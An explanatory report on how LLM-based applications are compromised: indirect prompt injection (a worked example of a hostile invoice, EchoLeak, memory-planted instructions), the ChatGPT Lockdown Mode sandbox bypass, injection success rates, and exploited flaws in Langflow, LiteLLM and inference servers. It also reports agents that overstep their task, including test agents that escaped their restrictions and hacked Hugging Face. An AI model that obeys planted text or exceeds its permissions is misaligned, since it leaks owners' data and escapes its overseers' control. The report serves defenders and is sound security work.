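# Attacks that compromise LLM-based applications: how they work, how fast the target is growing, and how they are detected

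## What is an LLM-based application, and when is it compromised?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large collections of writing, that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. By itself it can only return text. An LLM-based application is software that sends text to an LLM and uses the answer. It often has access to data and other programs, so the model's answer can cause it to send an email, change a record or make a payment. Examples include customer-service chatbots, assistants that search a company's files and programs that sort incoming mail.

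An LLM-based application is compromised when an attacker steers its actions or reads its data without the owner's permission. Some attacks use new methods that exploit the way models handle text, while others use old ones, such as stealing a password, tampering with a software package, or breaking into an unpatched server. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 papers on attacks and defences and describes both kinds. LLM-based systems face the same threats as ordinary software, plus others that come from the model and its integration.

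### The parts of an application

The model is a large file of numbers. An inference server loads that file into memory and uses it to answer requests. Some companies run their own inference server, while others send requests to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines for other companies' applications.

The context window is everything the model receives for one answer. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, including what the application is for, what tone to take and what it must not do. The user's request, any documents the application has fetched and the results of earlier actions follow. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the application sends all of this again each time. Developers can label the parts, but the model still receives a single stream of text, which can contain both the developer's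 instructions and an email from a stranger.

Retrieval means fetching documents from a store and adding them to the context window. Vectra AI, which sells attack-detection software, says on its page *LLM security* that the security boundary of an assistant that uses retrieval is the document collection, not the chat window. That seems right, because anyone who can add a file to the collection can get text into the model's context window, and anything in the collection may appear in an answer.

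A model acts on other systems by outputting a tool call, a request that the application run a named function, such as searching files or sending mail. The application's ordinary code, not the model, runs the function and adds the result to the context window. An agent is an application that chooses and carries out a series of such actions by itself. To act in the mail system, the application also needs an access token, a digital credential that lets one application act in another on a user's behalf without a password. The token limits what a tool call can do there, whatever text the model produces.

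The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting models to outside data and tools. MCP's *Architecture* (2025) describes how each outside system sits behind a "server" that offers its data and functions in a common form, while the application, called the "host", keeps the full conversation and enforces permissions and consent.

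A company can also put a gateway between its applications and the models they use. The gateway routes each request to a provider, counts usage against quotas and manages credentials, so it is a convenient place to enforce controls but also an attractive target for thieves. Gateways can also sit between applications and tools. Since the July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026), requests sent over the web include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow "search" and refuse "send" without parsing the rest of the message.

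### An invoice assistant

The example from here on is a fictional wholesaler with a few hundred suppliers. It has built an assistant that uses four tools to read supplier mail, look up contracts, draft payments and send replies.

| Tool | What it reaches | What the token permits | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | The shared invoice mailbox, including old correspondence; anyone can write to its address | Reading every message | None |
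| Search contracts | The contract store, with prices, discounts, contacts and bank details | Reading every supplier's contract | None |
| Draft payment | The payment queue in the accounting system | Creating and editing drafts | A finance clerk releases each payment |
| Send reply | The same mailbox | Sending to any address, with attachments | None |

The company issued three long-lived access tokens when it installed the assistant, one each for the mailbox, the contract store and the accounting system, and has not reviewed them since. The model runs at an inference provider. The company's gateway holds the API key, a secret string the provider uses to identify which customer to bill. Two of the three connectors are MCP servers from the maker of the office software. The third, for the accounting system, is an open-source MCP server that a volunteer maintains and that updates automatically.

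A supplier emails an invoice for 600 pallets, totaling 4,200 euros. The email's arrival starts the assistant, without an employee typing anything. The application puts the system prompt and the text of the email into a context window and sends it through the gateway to the provider. The model returns a tool call to search the contracts for this supplier. The application runs the search and adds the result to the context window: 7 euros a pallet, payment within 30 days, and a bank account number. It then sends the enlarged context window to the model. The price matches (600 times 7 is 4,200), and the model returns a tool call to draft a payment of that sum to the account in the contract. A third request returns a tool call to send a reply telling the supplier when to expect the money, and a fourth ends the task. Later, a clerk compares the draft with the invoice and releases the payment.

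The supplier's email, which was legitimate in this case, was in the context window for all four requests and could influence every tool call.

The wholesaler set its permissions to protect its money. The application needs human approval to make a payment, but not to search all contracts or send an email to any address. Neither of those two tools looks alarming alone, but together they are enough for exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system to a place the attacker controls.

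*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a worse design. In its scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's rights. The attacker can then modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm, because the actions in the audit log appear to be a trusted agent doing its job. The scenario is hypothetical, but its elements are ordinary.

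### What counts as compromise

The wholesaler's assistant is compromised if a stranger's email causes it to send out another supplier's prices. It is also compromised if a thief uses a stolen token to read the mailbox, even if the model never runs. A malicious email that has no effect is only an attempt, and counting it as a compromise overstates the damage.

In jailbreaking, by contrast, a user talks a chatbot into producing text that its maker trained it to withhold, such as instructions for something dangerous, but gains no access to anyone else's data. According to Cisco's summary, the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems published by the US standards institute NIST (2025) puts such "misuse violations" in their own class.

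It is harder to tell whether an application has been compromised when it has more rights than the person using it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software patches and has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider had no right to order that. In this pattern, which security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges carries out a request for someone with low ones. It fits the definition of compromise even though the attacker only made a request through the application's normal interface.

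The definition also excludes criminals who use a model as their own tool to write fraudulent mail or malicious code, since their victims may not own an LLM-based application. Moia and colleagues make the same distinction and exclude the consequences of misuse from their review. If the criminals run the model on a stolen key, however, the key's owner is also a victim, and this report covers that part of the crime.

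An agent that exceeds its task with no attacker involved is the hardest case to distinguish from a compromise. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent without access to email discovers that it can pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. In another, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters in shared storage. Both agents stay within their permissions and pursue the user's goal, but by routes the user never meant to authorise. NIST treats this as a separate category of risk, in which models take harmful actions "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

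ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) reported that in July 2026, agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The break-in was real, but the agents were exceeding the limits of a test, and no outside attacker was controlling them.

Defenders need this distinction because the remedies differ. If no attacker is involved, the owner has to narrow the task or the permissions, because there is no stolen token to revoke or hostile email to find. Both cases can first appear as an unexpected tool call made with a valid token.

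### Three ways in

Attackers reach these applications through the content they read, through the software and suppliers around the model, or with stolen credentials.

Content is the route that requires the least of an attacker. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the application reads on a user's behalf, and the model then follows them. Prompt injection, the wider class, is first on the risk list of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. To attack the invoice assistant this way, an attacker needs an email address and some patience, but no password. Every program in the chain may be working as its developers intended. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners mention phishing emails that carry instructions for agents monitoring a mailbox, and web search results that bring hostile text into the context window.

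A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a package, plug-in, model file or supplier they trust. The wholesaler's weak spot is the accounting connector, which installs whatever is published next from its maintainer's account, even if someone else has taken over that account. Attackers also publish tools with names close to those of legitimate ones and wait for a developer or an agent to pick the wrong one. The software around the model also includes the inference server and the gateway, and an attacker can break into either through an ordinary software flaw. Vectra AI claims that companies often run this layer without naming anyone responsible for its security, but it gives no figure and sells products to address the problem.

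An attacker with stolen credentials can skip the application. The invoice assistant depends on three tokens and one API key, and a thief with the mailbox token can read the correspondence directly while appearing to be a legitimate client. According to the agencies' guidance, keeping keys unchanged for long periods, sharing them among several agents, and storing them carelessly all make theft easier. The wholesaler does the first of these.

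Attackers can combine the routes. For instance, a tampered accounting connector could copy the token it uses and send it to the attacker. The attacker would then have access until someone revoked the token, even if the company had already removed the connector.

### Does the weakness lie in the model or in its access?

According to Help Net Security's *The rise of compromised LLM attacks*, the text published with an April 2025 video by Vectra AI researcher Sohrob Kazerounian for the security news site, the vulnerabilities "will not be in the LLM itself" but in how applications grant the model access to resources. The harms he had in mind were the exposure of large amounts of personal information, the disruption of essential services and the manipulation of decisions. Vectra AI's notice of the same video, also titled *The rise of compromised LLM attacks* (2025), makes the weaker claim that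 vulnerabilities "often stem from" the access that applications grant. One important flaw in the model itself would disprove the first claim but not the second.

Kazerounian works for a vendor that benefits more if the problem lies in its customers' systems, which its products can monitor, than if it lies inside a model that only the model's maker can change. That is a reason to test the claim, but hardly to reject it.

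There is a serious objection to the blunt version. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares models with databases. Attackers have long smuggled commands into databases by typing them into web forms. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never executes the input. A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training and labelling can make the model less likely to obey planted text, but David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent it from doing so. If he is right, the model itself has a fundamental weakness.

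Yet his advice is similar to Kazerounian's. He argues that because the model remains confusable, a successful injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct control of the application's tools, so the owner should limit those tools. He recommends that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The NCSC returned to the subject in August 2026, telling organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards inside a model or agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

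Applied strictly, the rule would make the invoice assistant useless. A stranger who writes to the mailbox has no right to search contracts, so the assistant could not search them either while handling his mail. A workable version would let the assistant open only the contract of the supplier whose verified address sent the mail, and reply only to that address. An attacker who had taken over a supplier's mailbox could still extract that supplier's terms, but not those of other suppliers.

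Harm through content therefore requires both a model that can mistake data for instructions and access worth abusing. Kazerounian's claim focuses on access, which the application's owner can change, so it is better as advice than as a diagnosis. It fits other routes of attack less well. Someone who steals the mailbox token doesn't exploit any decision about the *model's* access, although the token's scope still determines how much they can read.

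The claim can be tested by asking, for each documented case, whether the attack would have failed if the same model had narrower permissions, and whether it would have failed if the permissions were the same but the model ignored planted instructions.

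## How can a document or web page take control of an application?

Before a model processes the context window, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into a single sequence of numbers. The labels that developers put on parts of the context window become reserved tokens, which are also just numbers in that sequence.

To choose its next token, the model calculates how strongly each earlier token should affect the choice. It learned to do this from examples, and no rule in the program stops a token in an invoice from affecting a tool call. Such a rule is hardly possible, because the invoice assistant has to copy the amount from the invoice into the payment draft. Training makes a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works.

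Cleanly separating instructions from data would not solve the problem either, because whether a sentence is a legitimate instruction can depend on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from Microsoft's security response centre and the University of New South Wales, gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. That request is part of the content if the user wanted a summary, but a legitimate command if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Invoices often contain such requests. When a supplier writes "please quote our reference in your reply", a stranger is giving the assistant an instruction that the wholesaler wants it to follow.

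The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, when the usual attacker was a user typing into a chatbot. In *Not What You've Signed Up For*, Kai Greshake and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could place instructions in content that an application would later fetch, without ever interacting with the application. They tried this on Microsoft's new Bing Chat and on their own test applications. In one demonstration, hidden text on a web page made Bing Chat try to coax personal information out of its user. They also predicted that injections would persist in an application's memory and spread between applications by email.

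Web pages can carry malicious instructions for the same reason that invoices can. A browsing agent may receive a page's underlying code, including comments that the user doesn't see because browsers don't display them. Attackers have already planted instructions on public pages, and a later section gives counts.

### A hostile invoice

Suppose a small pallet supplier wants to know what its competitors charge the wholesaler. It sends a genuine invoice as a PDF and adds a paragraph under the total in white type on a white background. It words the paragraph as a routine processing note requesting that the reply include the other pallet suppliers' current prices.

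When the email arrives, the application extracts the text from the PDF without its colours, so the white paragraph enters the context window like the rest of the text. A clerk who opened the file would see an ordinary invoice.

The model first returns the usual tool call, a search for this supplier's contract. If the injection works, the model then returns a second search, for every pallet contract. The application runs that search too, because the token for the contract store permits reading all contracts. The results add prices, discounts and bank details to the context window. The model then drafts the correct payment, and its last tool call sends a reply that gives the payment date and the competitors' prices. The mailbox token permits this as well, so the data leave through the company's own mail system and address.

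The application makes five requests to the model for this invoice instead of the usual four. Nothing else looks wrong to the finance clerk, who finds a correct draft and releases it. Chang and colleagues call such attacks "task preserving" because the application does the job it was given as well as something else. Checking that the job got done will therefore not reveal the attack.

In this example, the assistant acted with its own standing permissions. Many workplace assistants instead act with the permissions of the employee using them, so planted text can give an attacker that employee's access. This makes a finance director's assistant a better target than a trainee's.

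An impostor could use the same route to steal money. He would pose as a supplier, print his own account number on the invoice, and hide a request in it to use that account instead of the one in the contract. The assistant would make its usual tool calls in the usual order, but the draft would contain the wrong account number. Chang and colleagues warn that checks on tool names and sequence miss this kind of change. The wholesaler's clerk might miss it too, because the clerk compares the draft with the invoice, which shows the same number. Comparing the draft with the contract would catch the change.

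Human approval is an even weaker safeguard when the person relies on the agent's account. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a seller attached instructions to its product description, which a personal agent read while helping a user choose. The seller knew nothing about the user and gave only generic instructions, but the agent drew on the user's notes and history to turn them into a personal argument for the product. Compared with neutral text, the instructions raised the share of cases in which the user authorised the seller's product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. Other language models played the users, so these figures do not measure how people would behave.

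### Three conditions for theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison named three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If the owner removes any one of them, the theft fails even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. The invoice assistant has all three. The table lists its permissions and shows which property the wholesaler would remove by withdrawing or narrowing each one.

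| Change to the assistant | Condition broken | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| No reading of mail | Untrusted content, unless suppliers wrote some of the stored contracts | Little, but the assistant has no work left |
| No searching of contracts | Private data, only in part | Extract old correspondence, because the mailbox token covers every message |
| No searching of contracts, and reading only the newest message | Private data | Corrupt the payment draft |
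| No drafting of payments | None | Steal prices exactly as before |
| No sending of replies | Channel outwards | Corrupt the payment draft |
| Replies only to the sender's address | None, if the sender is the attacker | Steal prices exactly as before |

The last row shows that narrowing one permission may not be enough. The pallet supplier is the sender, so limiting replies to the sender helps only if the assistant can open no contract except the sender's. The fifth row is probably the easiest repair. The assistant could fill in a fixed reply in which the model chooses only the payment date, or leave its draft for the clerk to send.

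Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change anything or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, Meta says it should run only under supervision, with a person or some other reliable check approving what it does.

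Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing records as well as sending data out. An invoice assistant that could no longer send replies would not meet Willison's conditions for data theft. It would still have all three of Meta's properties, because it reads strangers' mail, sees contracts and writes to the payment queue. The clerk's approval would then have to provide the supervision that Meta's rule requires, which is another reason for the clerk to check against the contract.

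Willison agreed with most of the rule but objected that two properties can be enough to do damage. For example, an agent that has no access to private data but reads strangers' text and can change things might delete a public order calendar because of an instruction in an email. He is right, so passing either test doesn't prove that an agent is safe. The tests do help an owner find designs in which one successful injection is enough to steal data.

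Applying either test requires a full list of the ways data can leave the application, and some of them do not look like communication. In one case that Chang and colleagues describe, an attacker wrote a hostile bug report in a public code repository on GitHub. An agent that a user had asked to fix the bug copied information from private repositories into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read it. In another case, a command-line application leaked customer data without using a tool for sending it. An instruction planted in a spreadsheet changed the characters in the model's answer, and when the Mac's Terminal program displayed that answer, it sent a network request containing the data.

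### EchoLeak

The best-known demonstration of a full attack chain is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail, documents and chats. Aim Labs, the research group of a company that sold protection for AI applications, published the attack in June 2025.

The attacker sent the victim one email from outside the company, containing instructions for Copilot disguised as ordinary business text. The victim did not have to open it, click on anything or reply. When the victim later asked Copilot a work question that the email seemed relevant to, Copilot retrieved the email along with the internal documents needed for the answer. This put the attacker's instructions and the company's private data in the same context window.

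The model was instructed to put sensitive information from that context into the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically, so the data could get out without Copilot sending mail or sharing a file. When the victim's browser displayed the answer, it requested the image from the attacker's server, and the request included the data.

Microsoft had several protections in place. A classifier, a program that sorts text into harmless and suspicious, examined incoming content for injected instructions. A filter was supposed to remove outside links and images from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy limited which servers the page could load images from. Aim Labs found a way past each of them. None of the protections made the most important check, whether text from outside the company had influenced what the assistant did with text from inside it.

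Aim Labs found the flaw through research rather than by investigating an attack, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, and there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. Outsiders cannot fully verify this because Microsoft holds the records that would show any exploitation.

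EchoLeak fails both parts of the test at the end of the previous section. A model that ignored planted instructions would have stopped the attack. Narrower access would also have stopped it, because the attack needed an assistant that combined outside mail and internal documents in the same answer, and a page that fetched images from elsewhere. But Microsoft had chosen to allow both on its customers' behalf. Kazerounian's advice to limit access is meant for the owner of an application, and a company that rents a finished assistant controls very little of how it works.

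### The Lockdown Mode flaw

In June 2026, OpenAI offered cautious ChatGPT users an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. It limits the network requests that could carry data from a conversation to an attacker, and is meant to prevent data theft even if an injection succeeds.

Researchers at Check Point, a security vendor, found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). The weakness was in the feature that previews web pages the model has written. ChatGPT runs these previews in a sandbox, an enclosed area that should have no access to the rest of the application or to outside servers. Check Point got content out of the sandbox, and Lockdown Mode's limits no longer applied to it there. An attacker could start the process with a crafted prompt, a shared conversation or a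 customised version of ChatGPT. In the desktop application, chat data could leave without the victim clicking anything.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and the details came out on 5 November. A week earlier, a firm called Parameter Labs had described a separate flaw in the same preview feature. That flaw let an attacker act inside the account of anyone who opened a shared conversation and clicked on the preview once.

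Lockdown Mode has the right goal, which is to leave no channel out of the application, and users with sensitive data still have good reason to turn it on. But it meets that goal only if no feature opens such a channel, including features that developers add later. A single preview window did open one, and no improvement to the model would have closed it.

### Instructions that stay in memory

EchoLeak worked only when the application retrieved the attacker's email. An injection lasts longer if the application saves it. Many assistants keep a memory, a file of notes about the user's preferences and past work, which the application adds to later context windows. If planted text causes the model to save the attacker's instruction as a note, the instruction returns in later conversations, even those unrelated to the original document.

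Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration of such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, carried by a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as requested, then asked whether the summary had been helpful. Any reply triggered the second half of the attack, in which Copilot stored a malicious instruction in its memory. That instruction influenced later answers that contained the user's secrets. Because the summary was good and the question polite, the user had little cause for suspicion.

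Suppose the wholesaler gave its assistant a memory so that the assistant could learn each supplier's habits. One hostile invoice could plant a rule in that memory to send a copy of every future invoice to an outside address. The rule would remain after the invoice was deleted, and blocking the supplier would not stop the copying, because the assistant would now apply the rule to mail from everyone else.

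Saving text to memory can also remove the record of where it came from. An application might treat email from outsiders as untrusted and restrict what the model may do after reading it, but it usually treats a note in memory as its own, even if the note contains an attacker's text. Chang and colleagues conclude that controls based on the source of a text do not cover this case unless the application also controls what it writes to memory and how it reuses it. The same gap weakens Meta's rule, which counts an agent's properties within one session, because memory carries text from a session with strangers into a session with private data.

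Owners can limit the damage by having the application record which document or message led to each note, and by preventing it from saving notes while text from outsiders is in the context window. After an attack, they have to inspect the memory as well as the mailbox, because the email that caused the odd behaviour may have arrived months earlier.

### How often do injections succeed?

Model makers publish attack success rates in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Several of them test with attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such contest. Its co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as staff of the British and American government institutes for AI testing, so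 the companies whose models are tested also helped design the test.

The newest Claude model is Opus 5.5, from September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test reported, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Opus 5's attack success rates are therefore a rough upper bound for Opus 5.5 on those tests. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, the model before it. In a separate test of agents that operate a web browser, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios.

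OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, tested on 1,810 Gray Swan attacks with safeguards on. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 27.0%. In OpenAI's own test with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for Sol.

Google's figure is the hardest to interpret. The Italian news site Punto Informatico reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the new model follows hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases, but does not name the test or the number of attempts. The blogger thezvi, in a review also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, called the model's resistance world class after reading Google's 217-page safety report, but complained that he often could not tell what the report's scores meant.

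| Model | Test | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | 1 | Not stated | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | 15 | Not stated | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not stated | Not stated | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, reported by OpenAI | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |
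| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 0.7% |

These numbers are most reliable for comparing successive models within a single maker's test. Progress on the attacks tested was real. Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's attacks was nearly two thirds lower than its predecessor's, and Astra's rate was more than two thirds lower than Sol's.

Whether a low success rate per attempt makes an application safe depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.2% and *n* = 15, this gives about 3%. Opus 5's measured 2.0% is a little lower, as one would expect if some scenarios resist every attempt while others give way easily. For 500 attempts the formula gives 63%, and sending 500 emails to an invoice mailbox costs almost nothing. The real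 figure could be lower, since Gray Swan's attacks come from practised contestants and most criminals would do worse per email, or higher, since a patient attacker would learn from failures, which the formula ignores. Willison's remark that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security applies here too, even though the share stopped is higher. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

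### Why rates from different tests cannot be compared

GPT-5.6 Sol has three published attack success rates. In OpenAI's GPT-Red test, 3.77% of indirect injections succeeded. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. OpenAI drew its 1,810 attacks from contests in the first part of 2026, and a different selection of attacks, a later version of the model or another setting could each produce a gap of that size. For the same reason, Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% should not be compared directly, even though both are labeled "Gray Swan" and "15 attempts".

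The task matters even more than the selection of attacks. In Gray Swan's set, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, 31.5% did, 63 times the rate, according to *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, an article on the technology news site VentureBeat. Safeguards lowered the browser rate to 0.5%. Results for an older model, Opus 4.6, also varied widely by task within one system card. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against it in a restricted coding environment failed. When it operated a graphical desktop, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

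Testers also calculate success rates differently. Some report the share of attempts that succeeded, while others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The second number is always at least as high as the first when each scenario gets the same number of attempts. Anthropic reported that 1.4% of all attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be far higher.

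Developers may also test a model with the same attacker they trained it against. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and then tested it with GPT-Red, so the 99.79% result is good evidence that the training worked against that attacker. Gray Swan's human contestants are a better guide to how Astra would handle attackers it wasn't trained against. Astra did much worse against them, though the two tests count attempts differently.

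All of these tests leave out many kinds of attack. Chang and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the injection is visible, whether it waits for a condition and whether it tries to alter the agent's memory. Most of the benchmarks concentrate on visible, self-contained instructions that take effect at once and leave the agent's memory unchanged. One has 208,095 separate attacks, all within four scenarios. Across all nine, 13% of the possible pairs of properties never occurred. Attacks split between several documents are rare in these tests, yet one worked in a demonstration against Devin, an agent that writes software. The first web page got Devin to serve its own files locally, and a second got it to open that server to the internet. Defences that examine incoming text have similar gaps, which a later section measures.

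A company choosing a model for an invoice assistant would therefore learn little from ranking the published rates. It could write a few hundred hostile invoices, including some with instructions to change a bank account or save a note for later, and run each one many times against every candidate model, using the assistant's real tools and dummy contracts. Then it could count the runs in which the assistant sent a price outside the company or a wrong account number to the payment queue.

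## How do attackers get in through the software around the model?

Even if a model ignores every planted instruction, attackers can still get in through the programs that load it, connect it to tools and pass its requests along. These attacks don't require the model to read anything. The programs have the same kinds of flaws as other server software, such as a function that can be called without a login or an image decoder that overruns its memory.

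Each publicly known software flaw has a CVE number and a record in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Vectra AI searched the NVD by product name on 25 August 2026 and found 129 records for Flowise, a tool for building agents, and 68 for LangChain, a library for connecting models to data and tools. The inference servers vLLM and Triton had 70 and 63, and the gateway LiteLLM had 30. These counts partly reflect how hard researchers have looked, so Flowise isn't necessarily less safe than LiteLLM. Still, a company running this software needs to patch it regularly.

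### Inference servers

A 2026 flaw in the vLLM inference server leaked a memory address, which an attacker could combine with a bug in an image-decoding library to run code on the server. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1. An intruder on an unpatched server could read every context window it processes and change the model's answers before they reach the application, which would run a forged tool call like any other.

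The wholesaler rents its model, so its inference provider has to install these fixes. A company that runs a model on its own machines to keep its data private has to install them itself.

Patching is harder when the maker doesn't accept that there is a flaw. Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines, lets anyone who can reach it over the network submit jobs. NVD rates this weakness (CVE-2023-48022) 9.8 out of 10 for severity but marks it as disputed, because Ray's maker says the software is meant only for strictly controlled networks. Attackers exploited the weakness in a campaign known as ShadowRay. Ray has offered a login since version 2.52.0, but Vectra AI points out that some companies' patching systems drop disputed records. Staff at those companies might never hear of the problem.

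### Langflow

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents with little programming. The user draws boxes for the prompt, the model, the document search and the tools, and joins them with lines. Langflow saves the drawing as a "flow" and runs it on a server. Some boxes contain Python code, so running a flow runs whatever code is in it.

The owner of a Langflow flow can make it public, for example so that customers can use a chatbot without logging in. When a visitor starts a public flow, the server should load the owner's saved version. Because of a flaw disclosed in March 2026 (CVE-2026-33017), the server also accepted flow data sent by the visitor, according to the advisory quoted in Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (2026). An attacker could send a flow containing their own code, and the server would run it without requiring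 a password.

That code runs with the Langflow server's permissions. The server needs API keys for the models, passwords for the databases and access tokens for the tools in its flows. An intruder can search the server's memory, settings and files for them. If the wholesaler had built its invoice assistant in Langflow, the intruder could take the mailbox and contract tokens and use them from anywhere.

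Attackers exploited the flaw within days of its publication. *Langflow < 1.9.0* (2026), an entry in a commercial scanner's list of flaws, dates the public record to 20 March. Five days later, according to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have used. CISA gave federal bodies until 8 April to fix it. Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, put the time from disclosure to compromise at 20 hours, and its figure is the only one available. Even without that figure, CISA's date shows that monthly patching would have been too slow.

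CISA had already added an earlier Langflow flaw to its list in May 2025. That flaw was in a function that checks users' code, which strangers could reach without logging in, as GCVE notes. The developers fixed it by requiring a login. They couldn't do the same for public flows, which have to work without one, so the server must instead refuse any flow data from visitors.

Another flaw was in the function that fetches users' profile pictures. A single request could read any file that Langflow could open, including the secret key that signs login tokens, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). Anyone who copies that key can create valid logins, and updating Langflow doesn't change the key, so owners have to replace it after updating. CrowdSec, a security vendor, saw 275 internet addresses attempt this attack between 19 and 31 August 2026, but the figure doesn't show how many attempts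 succeeded.

Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported on 1 September that hackers were using another flaw that let outsiders run Python code without a login. In October, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) again described exploitation attempts. These flaws are serious partly because Langflow normally runs code that users supply, so a missing check that would be a minor bug elsewhere can give an attacker control of the whole server.

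### Gateways

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many different models in one format. When it runs as a gateway for a whole company, it stores the keys to the company's model accounts.

When an application sends its own key to the LiteLLM gateway, the gateway looks the key up in a database. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, explains that LiteLLM put the key's text directly into the database command. An attacker could therefore read or change the database by sending part of a command instead of a key. Attackers began doing this at the end of April 2026, days after the flaw became public.

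This flaw can be fixed completely, unlike prompt injection. LiteLLM's developers could send the command and the key separately, which is the fix David C described for databases.

A second flaw came from LiteLLM's support for the Model Context Protocol. Users could preview a tool server before adding it, and the preview accepted a full configuration for that server. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that any logged-in user could run commands on the gateway's machine through the preview. The attacker could therefore be a malicious employee or an outsider with any one employee's gateway key. When combined with another flaw, the attack needed no login.

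### How many of these flaws do attackers use?

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue is the best official measure, because the agency adds a flaw only when it has evidence that someone has used it in an attack. On 25 August 2026, Vectra AI counted ten entries for LLM software among the catalogue's 1,675, or 0.6%. Six were for Langflow, two for LiteLLM, one for a newer flaw in Ray and one for MLflow, a program that manages models from training to use. CrowdSec also counted six Langflow entries in the 27 August edition.

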